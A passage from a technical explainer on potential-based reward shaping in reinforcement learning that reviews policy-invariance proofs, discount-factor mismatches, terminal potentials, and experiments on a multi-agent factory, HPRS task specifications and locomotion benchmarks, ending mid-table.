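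Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, doesn't change the reward. The agent learns Q-values from the primary reward and a separate set of values from the bonus. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, and the weight on the bonus falls steadily to zero, after which only the primary reward matters. With good bonuses, the method sped up learning on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. On the four-square grid, it also recovered from the bad bonus, but Behboudian and colleagues removed that bonus after 5 episodes and the good one after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the bonus is can't set the schedule that way.

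Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead take back the bonus at the end of the episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* deals with exploration bonuses, such as a reward for entering a rarely visited state. The agent collects these bonuses until the last step, which subtracts their accumulated total, adjusted for discounting. The proof requires that no bonus depend on future actions. It also shows that a terminal potential of zero is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, since the terminal potential here is whatever cancels the earlier bonuses.

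They tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also subtracted the average bonus from each step, so that the final deduction would not teach the agent to avoid the last part of an episode. With the strongest exploration bonus, the agent trained on the converted version converged after 1.26 million steps to a policy that took 51 steps per episode. The agent trained on the plain bonus converged after 6.07 million steps to a policy that took 62 steps per episode. Without any bonus, the agent never learned the task. With a lower γ and a weak bonus, the agent trained on the plain bonus converged fastest, and the agent with no bonus had the shortest episodes after training.

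The method fails in long episodes because the final penalty has to make up for all the discounting since the bonus was given. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 points on the last step. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and the agent never scored. A variant that subtracts each bonus one step later did worse than the plain exploration bonus. Policy-invariant explicit shaping did well at first, then declined as the weight on the bonus approached zero.

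Their own method keeps separate estimates of the return from the primary reward and the return from the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the primary reward alone, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good on the primary reward, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that it also looks at least as good overall. No potential can reproduce every reward of this kind. This is consistent with the 1999 necessity result because the method uses what the agent has learned about the particular environment.

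The best version phases in this correction gradually because early estimates are poor. It beat the plain exploration bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence from one game. The proof also assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve.

### Why the potential still matters

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

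*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes the connection between Φ and learning speed precise. Suppose two agents learn a table of Q-values from the same experience, but one receives shaping rewards and the other instead starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s). Every update changes both tables by the same amount, so the difference between them remains Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the two agents choose alike under all the usual rules for picking actions. With a table, a designer can therefore skip the shaping and start from better values. Shaping is still useful with neural networks, because their starting values are hard to set. The equivalence fails for potentials that change during training.

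A potential is an initial guess at how much return each state can lead to, and the ideal guess is the true optimal value. For a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated the optimal value as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they estimated the remaining steps by multiplying the estimated length of the direct trip by the share of subgoals still ahead. The same formula could work for a cart with several stops.

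Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the guess matters. Their agent sees only the squares around it and has to cross a strip of lava through a single gap. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path through the gap. They also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, with no penalty for increasing it. In the table, success is averaged over all of training, and the last column covers the first 500,000 steps. Each row is based on ten runs.

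| Added reward | Average success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approaching only | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |

The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. The shortest-path potential had a borderline advantage over no shaping here (p = 0.0499) and a clearer one when the agent saw a smaller area (p = 0.007). To compute the shortest-path potential, the designer has to know where the gap is, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

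The deaths in lava are a side effect of the zero terminal potential. Both potentials are negative until the goal, so any ending brings a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that. The guarantee doesn't prevent accidents during training, which would matter with a real cart.

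### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant to Φ in every state except terminal ones also preserves the optimal policies, but it can change how quickly the agent learns. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the primary reward is −1 per step. The total reward may be negative even for a good move. The agent's estimate for that move then drops below its estimates for moves it hasn't tried, so it tries something else next time.

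Müller and Kudenko choose the constant so that moves to more promising states tend to raise the agent's estimate and other moves lower it. If Q-values start at Q₀ and the usual primary reward is r, the shift should add (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to every step before the last. In the example, this amount is 1.

On a grid with a reward only at the goal, agents learned from starting values of −1, 0 or 1. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, receiving a reward of −1 per step. Of the several shifts used to train neural networks on this task, only 0 and 1 solved it reliably, and 1 gave the best policies.

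The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode. On the grid with −1 per step, the matching shift made the potential strongly negative, so ending the episode anywhere earned a large reward. Some runs kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that on a map with a wall instead of lava and the smaller field of view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents without shaping learned. A negative potential gives a small positive reward for every step, even for standing still, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of 10 agents still failed, and the cause is unknown.

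### Potential differences and direct payment on a humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared potential-based shaping with the more common practice in robotics of rewarding the agent directly for being in a good state. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, effort and safety limits. They added three terms to it, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m and well-aligned leg joints. One version rewarded the robot for the value of each term at every step, while the other used the terms as potentials and rewarded only changes in their values.

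Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but the results were more consistent. Over ten runs, the variance of the final baseline reward was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with the extra terms added directly to the reward, and 2.025 with the baseline reward alone. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, performance changed far less with potentials than with directly added terms. When directly added terms had large weights, the robot maximised them and ran less well. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

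Jeon and colleagues found training unstable when they discounted the potentials, so they used γ = 1 in the shaping formula and 0.99 in the learning algorithm. Because these values differ, the theorem no longer guarantees exact invariance, and the experiment is not a clean test of it. The results still support using potentials to reduce the work of tuning weights.

The average body height was 0.596 m when the height term was rewarded directly and 0.639 m when it was used as a potential. With the potential, the robot can run at whatever height works best, which is fine if the height term is only guidance but not if the robot has to fit under something.

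## Training on the requirements alone, without a primary reward

A designer who starts from a specification doesn't yet have a primary reward for potential-based shaping to protect. One option is to train the agents without one. *SAT-MARL* (Specification Aware Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning; Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) puts every requirement on a simulated factory into a single potential function and rewards the agents only for changes in that potential.

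### A factory with up to eight agents

The factory is a 5 × 5 grid of machines of several types. Each agent carries one item from an entry on the left to machines that perform four randomly chosen tasks on it, and then to an exit on the right. The tasks come in two pairs. The agent can complete the tasks within a pair in either order, but must finish the first pair before it starts the second. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, join the queue for the machine at its position, or wait. A machine processes one item per step, and an agent in a queue can do nothing else.

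Only the entry, the exit and four larger squares can hold more than one agent, so agents that meet head-on elsewhere block each other. Forbidding certain moves would prevent collisions, but the agents could still deadlock, so they have to learn to make way for each other.

The functional requirement is to complete all items as fast as possible. Three non-functional requirements are soft: agents should use only the type of machine the task needs, stay on the paths between squares, and avoid colliding with other agents. The one hard requirement is that every agent must freeze while an emergency signal is active.

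An agent in this simulator gains little or nothing by breaking a soft requirement. Using the wrong machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to leave the path or enter a full square stays where it is. But ignoring the emergency signal lets an agent finish sooner. So the experiments with soft requirements mostly test whether penalties help agents unlearn useless actions, and only the emergency signal tests what happens when two requirements conflict.

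### Requirements as counters

The potential is a weighted sum of counters that start at zero:

Φ = α · items completed + β · tasks finished − δ · steps taken − ζ · machine uses − η · path violations − θ · collisions − ι · emergency violations

Ritz and colleagues compared seven sets of weights, or schemes.

| Weight on each | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | rx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed item (α) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
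| Finished task (β) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step (δ) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Machine use (ζ) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0, later 0.2 |
| Path violation (η) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Collision (θ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0, later 0.4 |
| Emergency violation (ι) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, later 1 |

Both r0 and r1 cover only the functional requirement. An agent earns nothing under r0 until its item is complete, while r1 gives it a point for each task. The r5 scheme includes all the requirements from the start. The last scheme, rx, ends with the same weights as r5 but begins with only the terms for tasks, steps and path violations.

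In most of the experiments, the reward for a step was Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount factor. A counter never goes down, so this difference is an ordinary reward for what happened during the step. For example, an agent that bumps into another under r5 gets −0.4 for the collision and −0.1 for the step. A simple list of bonuses and penalties would give the same rewards without using a potential.

Any bonus for an event can be written as a difference in potential, as long as the state includes a count of those events. For the approach bonus that made the warehouse cart shuttle back and forth, the potential is the number of steps that have brought the cart closer. Writing a reward as a difference therefore doesn't make it safe. Multiplying the new potential by the discount factor, as the shaping formula does, would make this one safe. At γ = 0.99, a cart that has already taken n steps closer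 earns 0.99(n + 1) − n for the next one. The first earns 0.99, the hundredth earns 0, and later ones earn negative reward. Over an endless run, the discounted gains and losses cancel.

In r5, a path violation carries the same penalty as one step, using a machine the same as two steps, a collision the same as four, and an emergency violation the same as ten, which equals the reward for finishing a task. An agent shouldn't be able to offset the violation of a hard requirement with rewards earned elsewhere, which is why some methods use constraints instead of penalties. The machine term seems to penalize correct uses too. If so, each item incurs at least 0.8 in machine-use penalties, and finishing a task yields a net reward of 0.7 after the machine and step penalties.

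The potential is made of counters, which never decrease, so the agent cannot win back a penalty. If the parking rover were instead rewarded for changes in its bumper term, which is a momentary reading, it would lose 3/11 when it hit something at full force and regain 3/11 when it pulled away, for a net penalty of zero. Counters also avoid the rover's problem with time, where a term collected at every step adds up to more than its weight. Here each collision subtracts 0.4 once, however long the episode lasts.

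### What the agents are maximising

Without a primary reward, the return consists entirely of shaping rewards. What it measures depends on whether the shaping formula uses the same γ as the learning algorithm and whether the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero.

Suppose the designer follows the standard advice on both, with the same γ and a terminal potential of zero. Every policy then has a return of −Φ(s₀), because shaping lowers every policy's value by Φ(s), as Ng and colleagues showed, and without a primary reward that value is zero before shaping. This return is 0 when all the counters start at zero. The guarantee still holds, but it only means that policies which were equally good before shaping remain equally good.

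Under r1 with γ = 1, for example, an agent that finishes its four tasks in 30 steps gains 4 points for the tasks and loses 3 for the steps, and the drop to a potential of zero at the end removes the remaining point. An agent that stands at the entry for 50 steps loses 5 points and regains them at the end, so both agents total zero. This cancellation, which Grześ recommended, is useful when a primary reward remains, but here there is none, so with several agents every combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

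If there is no discounting and the final state keeps its potential, the return is Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), the final score. This is probably what most designers have in mind when they turn a specification into a weighted sum. The agent gets feedback throughout the episode, but only the totals at the end count. The designer could get the same rewards by giving the final score as a primary reward on the last step and adding potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero, so the specification already contains an implicit primary reward.

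In their first three experiments, Ritz and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping formula and γ = 0.95 in the learning algorithm. Each potential between the first and the last then enters the return twice. On arrival in s_t it counts positively with a factor of γᵗ⁻¹, and on departure it counts negatively with a factor of γᵗ. These no longer cancel, and (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(s_t) is left over. Adding everything up gives

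return = γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Φ(s_{N−1})]

The terms in the square brackets reward the agent for having a high score early. The table compares two three-step runs that end with the same score. In one, the potential rises on the first step (0, 1, 1, 1), and in the other it rises on the last step (0, 0, 0, 1). If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the last number in each run becomes 0.

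| γ in shaping | γ in learning | Final potential | Return, early progress | Return, late progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Kept | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 1 | Kept | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | Kept | 1 | 0.9025 |
| 1 | 0.95 | Set to zero | 0.0975 | 0 |

Only the mismatched discount factors distinguish between the two runs. The reason is easier to see if we split the reward for one step into two parts:

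Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is standard shaping. The rest acts as a primary reward equal to a fixed share of the agent's current score at every step, which is a twentieth at γ = 0.95. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid had the same mismatch, with a share of a hundredth, but it also had an explicit reward for running that defined the task.

A preference for early progress suits a factory that is supposed to work fast, but it would add a requirement to a specification that doesn't mention speed. Discounting also changes how the penalties compare. Measured from the start of the episode, the penalty for a collision is 0.4 on the first step and 0.054 on the fortieth. Finishing after 30 steps instead of 50 avoids 2.0 in step penalties before discounting, but only 0.28 after. The penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for four steps only when the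 collision and the steps happen at about the same time.

Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that the shaping guarantee requires a single γ, but they give two reasons for not worrying about a mismatch. The practical effect appeared negligible in their fourth experiment, and there is no proof that deep Q-learning finds an optimal policy anyway. The second reason confuses whether an algorithm finds the best policy with which policy is best. Without a primary reward, the mismatch helps define the task, so it greatly changes which policy is best.

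*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not treat similar rewards as potential-based shaping, because they leave out the discount correction, and it attaches no guarantee to them. It also notes that a bonus for reaching a milestone may change which of two runs scores higher, even if the agent can collect it only once. The factory's bonuses for finished tasks are of this kind. *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Müller and colleagues, 2022), an extended account of the factory work, describes the method as embedding the requirements in the reward function. That description is better than "shaping" because the potential defines the task here.

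### What happened with fixed weights

The evidence that the method works is experimental. Ritz and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps and repeated each training run ten times. They counted violations separately from the reward and measured speed by the step at which the last agent finished its tasks. They report the results as learning curves, which show the directions of the effects more clearly than their sizes.

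The experiments used three learning algorithms. With DQN (deep Q-network), each agent trains its own neural network to estimate Q-values and receives rewards for its own counters. With VDN (value decomposition networks) and QMIX, the agents share one reward based on the whole team's counters, and the algorithm must estimate each agent's contribution. VDN models the team's Q-value as the sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value.

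Four DQN agents trained with r0 did not learn a working policy. Its only positive reward comes after an agent has found four suitable machines in a permitted order, which seldom happens by chance. The agents did learn with r1, which splits that reward into one point per task. The split changes the objective slightly, since finishing three of the four tasks now earns three points instead of none, but finishing all four quickly is still the best outcome.

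Agents trained on r1 still broke the soft requirements. Adding penalties for all of them, as in r5, clearly reduced the violations without making the four agents slower. Tests of one penalty at a time showed that the requirements behaved differently:

- A small penalty was enough to minimise path violations, and it had no effect on speed.
- A small penalty also minimised the use of wrong machines, but the agents took longer to finish, and the delay grew with the penalty.
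- Collisions required a larger penalty, and only large ones slowed down learning.

The simulator's rules may explain some of this. Each step already reduces the reward by 0.1, and leaving the path wastes a step, so the agents had a reason to stop leaving it even without a separate penalty. An agent waiting for a full square loses no more reward by trying to enter than by standing still, and it gets in as soon as there is room. Under r1, bumping into others may then be a sensible way to queue, and a penalty has to outweigh that advantage. Agents find out which machines are useful by trying them, so a penalty for each use penalizes that exploration. These explanations are inferences from the rules, and the experiments didn't test them separately.

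With eight agents, complying with the requirements started to take extra time. Under all three algorithms, r5 led to fewer violations than r1 but also to more steps. QMIX had the most violations under both schemes. VDN had fewer than DQN under r1 and more under r5, so a set of weights that works well with one algorithm may not be the best for another.

Ritz and colleagues suggest that results like these could improve the specification itself, since a requirement that turns out to be unnecessary in the reward function may not belong in the specification either. This is risky advice when the simulator blocks violations that could happen in the real system. An agent that tries to drive off the path in the simulation stays where it is, while a real vehicle might hit a machine. The real factory would still need that requirement, even if the agent could be trained without the penalty.

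### Adding requirements gradually

The eight agents may have been slow under r5 because the reward was hard to begin training with, not because its requirements were difficult to meet. An untrained agent acts almost at random and incurs every penalty before it learns that finishing tasks earns points. Ritz and colleagues drew on curriculum learning, which starts training with an easy version of a problem and makes it harder over time. Under rx, the agents first learned from tasks, steps and path violations. Penalties for machine use and collisions were introduced during training, with changes at episodes 2,000 and 3,000. By the end, the reward function was the same as r5.

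Violations rose briefly after each change and then fell almost to their level under r5. With DQN, the number of steps also came close to that under r1, so the agents complied with nearly all the requirements and lost little time. The benefit was smaller with the other two algorithms. QMIX's final speed was between its speeds under r1 and r5, and it took longer to reduce its violations. The changes disrupted VDN, which finished only slightly faster than under r5.

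Since rx and r5 end with the same weights, they have the same optimal policies, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. But after each change to rx, Ritz and colleagues also raised the share of random actions back to 25% and reset the optimiser's momentum, its running average of recent updates. The r5 agents did not get this extra exploration. Training r5 with the same resets at the same episodes would show how much of the improvement is due to introducing the requirements gradually.

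Later work on robots supports the general idea with more detail on how to carry it out. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide the reward into a base part for the task and an auxiliary part for behaviour, such as smooth movement or low effort. The full reward is

(1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary

The weight w is 0 in the first phase of training and then rises to its target. The experiments compared two standard algorithms for continuous control, TD3 and SAC, trained with this schedule against the same algorithms trained on the full reward throughout.

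| Environments | Measure | Full reward throughout | Base reward first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 simulated control tasks | Average base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 12 simulated control tasks | Average full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 robot-arm tasks (w = 0.25) | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

On the robot-arm tasks, an auxiliary weight of only 0.25 made agents that had it from the start much less successful. At higher weights, the agents with the schedule also became less successful, though they stayed ahead. In some environments the schedule lowered the full reward. Freitag and colleagues found that this happened mostly where the base reward was low and agents could score well on the auxiliary part without learning the task, for example by staying still to score well on smoothness. The averages come from only three runs per setting, but the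 pattern is similar across different tasks. An earlier study, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), compared eight weights on the constraint terms and found that starting with the task made agents better at it, while their scores on the constraint terms stayed about the same.

The designer still has to decide when to add the remaining requirements. In the factory, the changes came at fixed episodes. Freitag and colleagues tried several automatic rules, including one that switches once the base reward reaches a given level. The right level varies by task, so they propose waiting until the base reward stops improving. Their rule fits a trend line to recent rewards and switches when the line is nearly flat. Because the line is also flat before an agent has learned anything, the rule also requires the base reward to be more than 1.5 times the reward from random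 actions.

DQN, TD3 and SAC store past steps with their rewards and learn from them repeatedly, so changing the weights also makes the stored rewards out of date. Freitag and colleagues store the base and auxiliary rewards separately and recalculate the total with the current weight whenever the agent reuses a step. They found that reusing earlier experience in this way was critical for stable training. In the factory, the replay buffer held up to 20,000 steps, or 400 full episodes for one agent. Without recalculation, agents there would keep learning from rewards based on the old weights for hundreds of episodes after a change. Recalculation is simple with counters, because the program can store each counter's increase and apply the weights later.

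A designer can also tighten a limit on constraint violations instead of raising a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) starts with no limit on violations of the state constraints, so the agent first learns only to get from the start to the target. The limit in the second stage depends on how well the first policy respected the constraints, and it reaches zero by the last stage.

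All these schedules let the agent break requirements freely while it learns the task. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real factory floor the postponed requirements may be the ones that protect people and machines.

### The emergency signal

Only the fourth factory experiment has a real conflict between requirements. Six DQN agents had to finish their tasks and also freeze whenever the emergency signal was active. Under r5, the agents learned never to break the emergency rule and rarely broke the others, but they didn't all finish within 50 steps. Under rx, with a single change around episode 2,500, the agents kept violations of every requirement low and finished in reasonable time.

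This result looks like the best evidence for the method, but it is also the hardest to explain. To satisfy the conditions of the shaping theorem in this experiment, Ritz and colleagues set γ to 1 in the learning algorithm as well, and moved the agents to an extra state with a potential of zero at the end of each episode. But with a single γ, a terminal potential of zero and no primary reward, every policy has the same return. An agent that freezes for the whole episode gets the same return as one that finishes its tasks and obeys the signal, so training on this reward should give agents no lasting incentive to complete their tasks.

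Ritz and colleagues don't discuss this problem. It is an inference from their description of the set-up, and the agents could have learned anyway in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is that the final deduction never reached the learning algorithm. The step counts in this experiment go up to 51, so the simulation included an extra step, but the program may not have stored that step and its reward for training. In that case, the agents were maximising the final score, which is a sensible objective.

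The agents may also have lacked the information to link the deduction at the end to a particular collision or finished task. They act on local observations, and if these don't include the counters, the network can only learn to predict an average deduction. The immediate reward for finishing a task would then still influence the agents' choices, even though the deduction cancels it in the true return.

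Alternatively, the preference for work may have been temporary. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that shaping rewards alone have the same effect on a table of Q-values as higher starting values for states with a higher potential. The agent therefore moves towards those states early on, but the preference fades as its estimates become accurate, and 5,000 episodes may not have been enough for that.

A record of the rewards that the learning algorithm received over a few complete episodes would narrow down the cause. If the rewards add up to the final score, the deduction was missing. If they add up to zero whatever the agents did, the deduction was there, and the cause must be what the agents could observe or how long they trained. Longer training would help distinguish between these two causes, since a temporary preference should disappear.

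Until then, the experiment can't show that mismatched discount factors are harmless. It changed the number of agents, the requirements, the discount factor and the terminal potential at once, and it included no run with the old discount factor for comparison. A designer who wants to train on the requirements alone can avoid this problem by declaring the final score as the primary reward. Shaping then has a primary objective to preserve, and the terminal potential can safely be zero.

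## Keeping a primary reward and ranking the other requirements

A designer can make the requirement that defines success the primary reward and use the other requirements as guidance, instead of turning the whole specification into one score. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this, HPRS, that needs no weights. It ranks the requirements and multiplies each one's score by the scores of all the more important ones. The journal version, *HPRS* (2025), adds a written-out proof and increases the number of benchmarks from five to eight.

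### Four operators and three ranks

The designer writes each requirement as a condition on the state, such as "the distance to the nearest shelf is above zero", and puts one of four operators in front of it.

| Operator | A run satisfies the requirement if | Rank | Example for the warehouse cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensure | the condition holds in every state | Safety | Never touch a shelf |
| achieve | the condition holds in at least one state | Target | Reach the loading bay |
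| conquer | the condition holds from some state until the end | Target | Reach the bay and stay there |
| encourage | (always satisfied) | Comfort | Take at most ten steps |

Each requirement's operator determines its rank, so the designer doesn't have to set priorities separately. Safety comes before the target and the target before comfort, while requirements of the same rank have no order. A specification can have any number of safety and comfort requirements but must have exactly one target. Because a comfort requirement, written with "encourage", always counts as satisfied, a very uncomfortable run can still be a success.

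The primary reward is 1 for each step that ends in a state where the target's condition holds, and 0 otherwise. An episode stops at the first safety violation or at the time limit. Under "achieve", it also stops when the agent reaches its target, so the agent can earn the reward only once, and its expected undiscounted return equals its probability of success. Under "conquer", the episode continues after the agent reaches the target, so the agent earns more by arriving early and staying.

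### Multiplying the scores

A safety requirement scores 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort requirements also score 1 if their condition holds, but otherwise their score falls linearly to 0 at the worst possible measurement. For example, if a car should drive at 2 metres per second or more and the worst case is standing still, a speed of 1.5 metres per second scores 0.75.

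With one safety requirement, the potential is

Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of the comfort scores)

Suppose the safety score is 1, the target score 0.6, and the two comfort scores 0.9 and 0.5. The potential is then

1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.44

If the agent violates the safety requirement, every term contains a 0, so the potential is 0. If there are several safety requirements, each one the agent satisfies still adds 1. With three, a state that violates one has a potential of at most 2 and a safe state has at least 3, so safe states always rank above unsafe ones.

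With the product, comfort adds nothing at the start of the task, when the target score is 0, and adds more as the agent gets closer to the target. An agent therefore can't build up potential by sitting still in perfect comfort, as it could with a weighted sum.

The ranking of the target above comfort is much looser. If the agent in the example raises its target score to 0.8 while its comfort scores drop to 0.3 and 0.2, its potential falls from 2.44 to 2.20. The effect grows with the number of comfort requirements. Berducci and colleagues' main example is a car that has to complete a lap without touching the walls, with five comfort requirements on its position, speed and steering. Halfway round with every comfort score at 1, the car's potential is 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. At the finish line with every comfort score at 0, its potential is 2.

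As in a weighted sum, the designer's choices about how to scale a measurement or split a requirement still act like weights. Because the safety score is all-or-nothing, the potential drops only when the car breaks the rule, so the agent gets no warning as the car approaches a wall.

### What the guarantee would protect

HPRS adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the primary reward at each step. According to a corollary in both versions of the paper, an optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the primary reward alone.

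If that is true, comfort is not part of the objective, because the primary reward depends only on the target. Safety is barely part of it, because a collision only takes away the agent's chance of reaching the target in that episode. Suppose one policy delivers the box in 90% of runs and hits a shelf in the other 10%, while another delivers it in 85% and runs out of time in the rest without hitting anything. The first policy earns a higher primary reward on average, even though it is the only one that hits shelves.

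Bahrpeyma describes the classical method as training an agent on the primary reward plus a shaping reward, but judging it on the primary reward alone. Berducci and colleagues also judge their agents on safety and comfort, so they expect the shaping potential to do more than speed up learning.

The proof in *HPRS* doesn't fully establish the corollary. It assumes no discounting and, like the standard proof, subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal Q-values. This step works in the middle of an episode but fails at terminal states, whose value is 0 with or without shaping because no actions follow. The proof requires that value to be −Φ(s), which is true only if the terminal potential is zero, and the paper never sets it to zero.

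The table shows how much this matters for the car with five comfort requirements. It gives the undiscounted return without the starting potential, which is the same for every run.

| How the run ends | Terminal potential kept | Terminal potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out halfway round, in perfect comfort | 4 | 0 |
| Lap completed, all comfort scores at 0 | 3 | 1 |
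| Lap completed in perfect comfort | 8 | 1 |

If the terminal potential is kept, an agent gets a higher return by stopping halfway in comfort than by finishing in discomfort, so the guarantee fails. But the terminal potential also makes a crash worse than running out of time. Setting it to zero would restore the guarantee but remove the extra penalty for crashing.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes another drawback of setting terminal potentials to zero. When only the goal brings a reward, every run that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. The paper's method leaves the terminal potentials non-zero.

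The experiments also depart from the proof's assumption about discounting, because Berducci and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99 but left γ out of the shaping formula. The first factory experiments had the same mismatch. Here it effectively adds a reward of one hundredth of the current potential at every step.

### How comfort could improve anyway

Even with exact policy invariance, shaping can favour comfort when several policies are optimal. Without discounting, a smooth lap and a jerky lap both earn 1. Shaping preserves this tie, but the potential can influence which lap the agent learns by steering early exploration towards comfortable states. With γ = 0.99, a faster lap earns more, so only equally fast policies tie.

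The agents may also have stopped learning before they reached an optimal policy, and the guarantee doesn't apply before that point. In that case, they learned to provide comfort early in training, and more training could remove this behavior.

The terminal potential directly rewards the agent for driving comfortably, but without discounting, this reward depends only on the last state. A car could drive badly for most of the lap and still earn it by smoothing out its steering just before the finish.

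The mismatched discount factors reward comfort along the way. Suppose one comfort score drops from 1 to 0 for ten steps while the car is about halfway round. The potential falls by 0.5 and rises by 0.5 ten steps later, but discounting reduces that gain to 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.45. The lapse therefore lowers the agent's return by about 0.05. With γ in the shaping formula, or with no discounting, the loss would be exactly zero. So the agents had a lasting incentive to drive comfortably, but its size depends on γ, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

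### A metric that keeps the ranks apart

Since every reward function has its own scale, Berducci and colleagues compare agents with a separate policy-assessment metric:

F = safety + ½ × target + ¼ × comfort

For each run, safety and target are each 1 if the agent met every requirement of that rank and 0 otherwise. Comfort is the share of steps on which a comfort condition held, averaged over the comfort requirements. F is at most 0.75 for an unsafe run, at most 1.25 for a safe run that misses the target, and at least 1.5 for a safe run that reaches it. Comfort therefore cannot make up for missing the target, so F enforces the ranking more strictly than the potential does.

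This holds for single runs but not for averages. In one benchmark, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad next to an obstacle. Agents trained on the environment's original reward met the safety requirements in 98% of test runs, and in 72% they also landed on the pad. For agents trained with HPRS, both figures were 91%. With comfort left out, the average F is 1.34 for the original reward and about 1.37 for HPRS, even though the HPRS agents broke a safety requirement more than four times as often. A designer who treats safety as a hard requirement would prefer the agents trained on the original reward, despite their lower average.

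### Results on eight benchmarks

The journal experiments cover the lander, a pole balanced on a moving cart, a two-legged walker on flat and on difficult ground, the car driving its lap, a car following another car, a four-legged robot called Ant, and a humanoid. Each specification has five to seven requirements. Berducci and colleagues trained ten agents per task and reward function and tested each agent in 50 episodes.

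The evaluation compares HPRS with the reward function that experts wrote for each environment and with two weighted sums. One sum gives every requirement a weight of 1, and the other gives 1 to safety, 0.5 to the target and 0.25 to comfort. The main figure in the table is the percentage of test runs that met all the safety requirements and the target. The figure in brackets weights those successes by comfort.

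| Task | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 78 (75) | 90 (87) | 78 (75) | 87 (84) |
| Lander | 72 (72) | 91 (90) | 91 (91) | 91 (89) |
| Walker, flat ground | 99 (51) | 40 (19) | 43 (20) | 96 (48) |
| Walker, difficult ground | 29 (17) | 3 (2) | 3 (2) | 85 (44) |
| Driving a lap | 74 (20) | 69 (32) | 75 (35) | 73 (33) |
| Following a car | 97 (34) | 73 (35) | 81 (37) | 99 (46) |
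| Ant | 96 (23) | 73 (44) | 7 (5) | 90 (44) |
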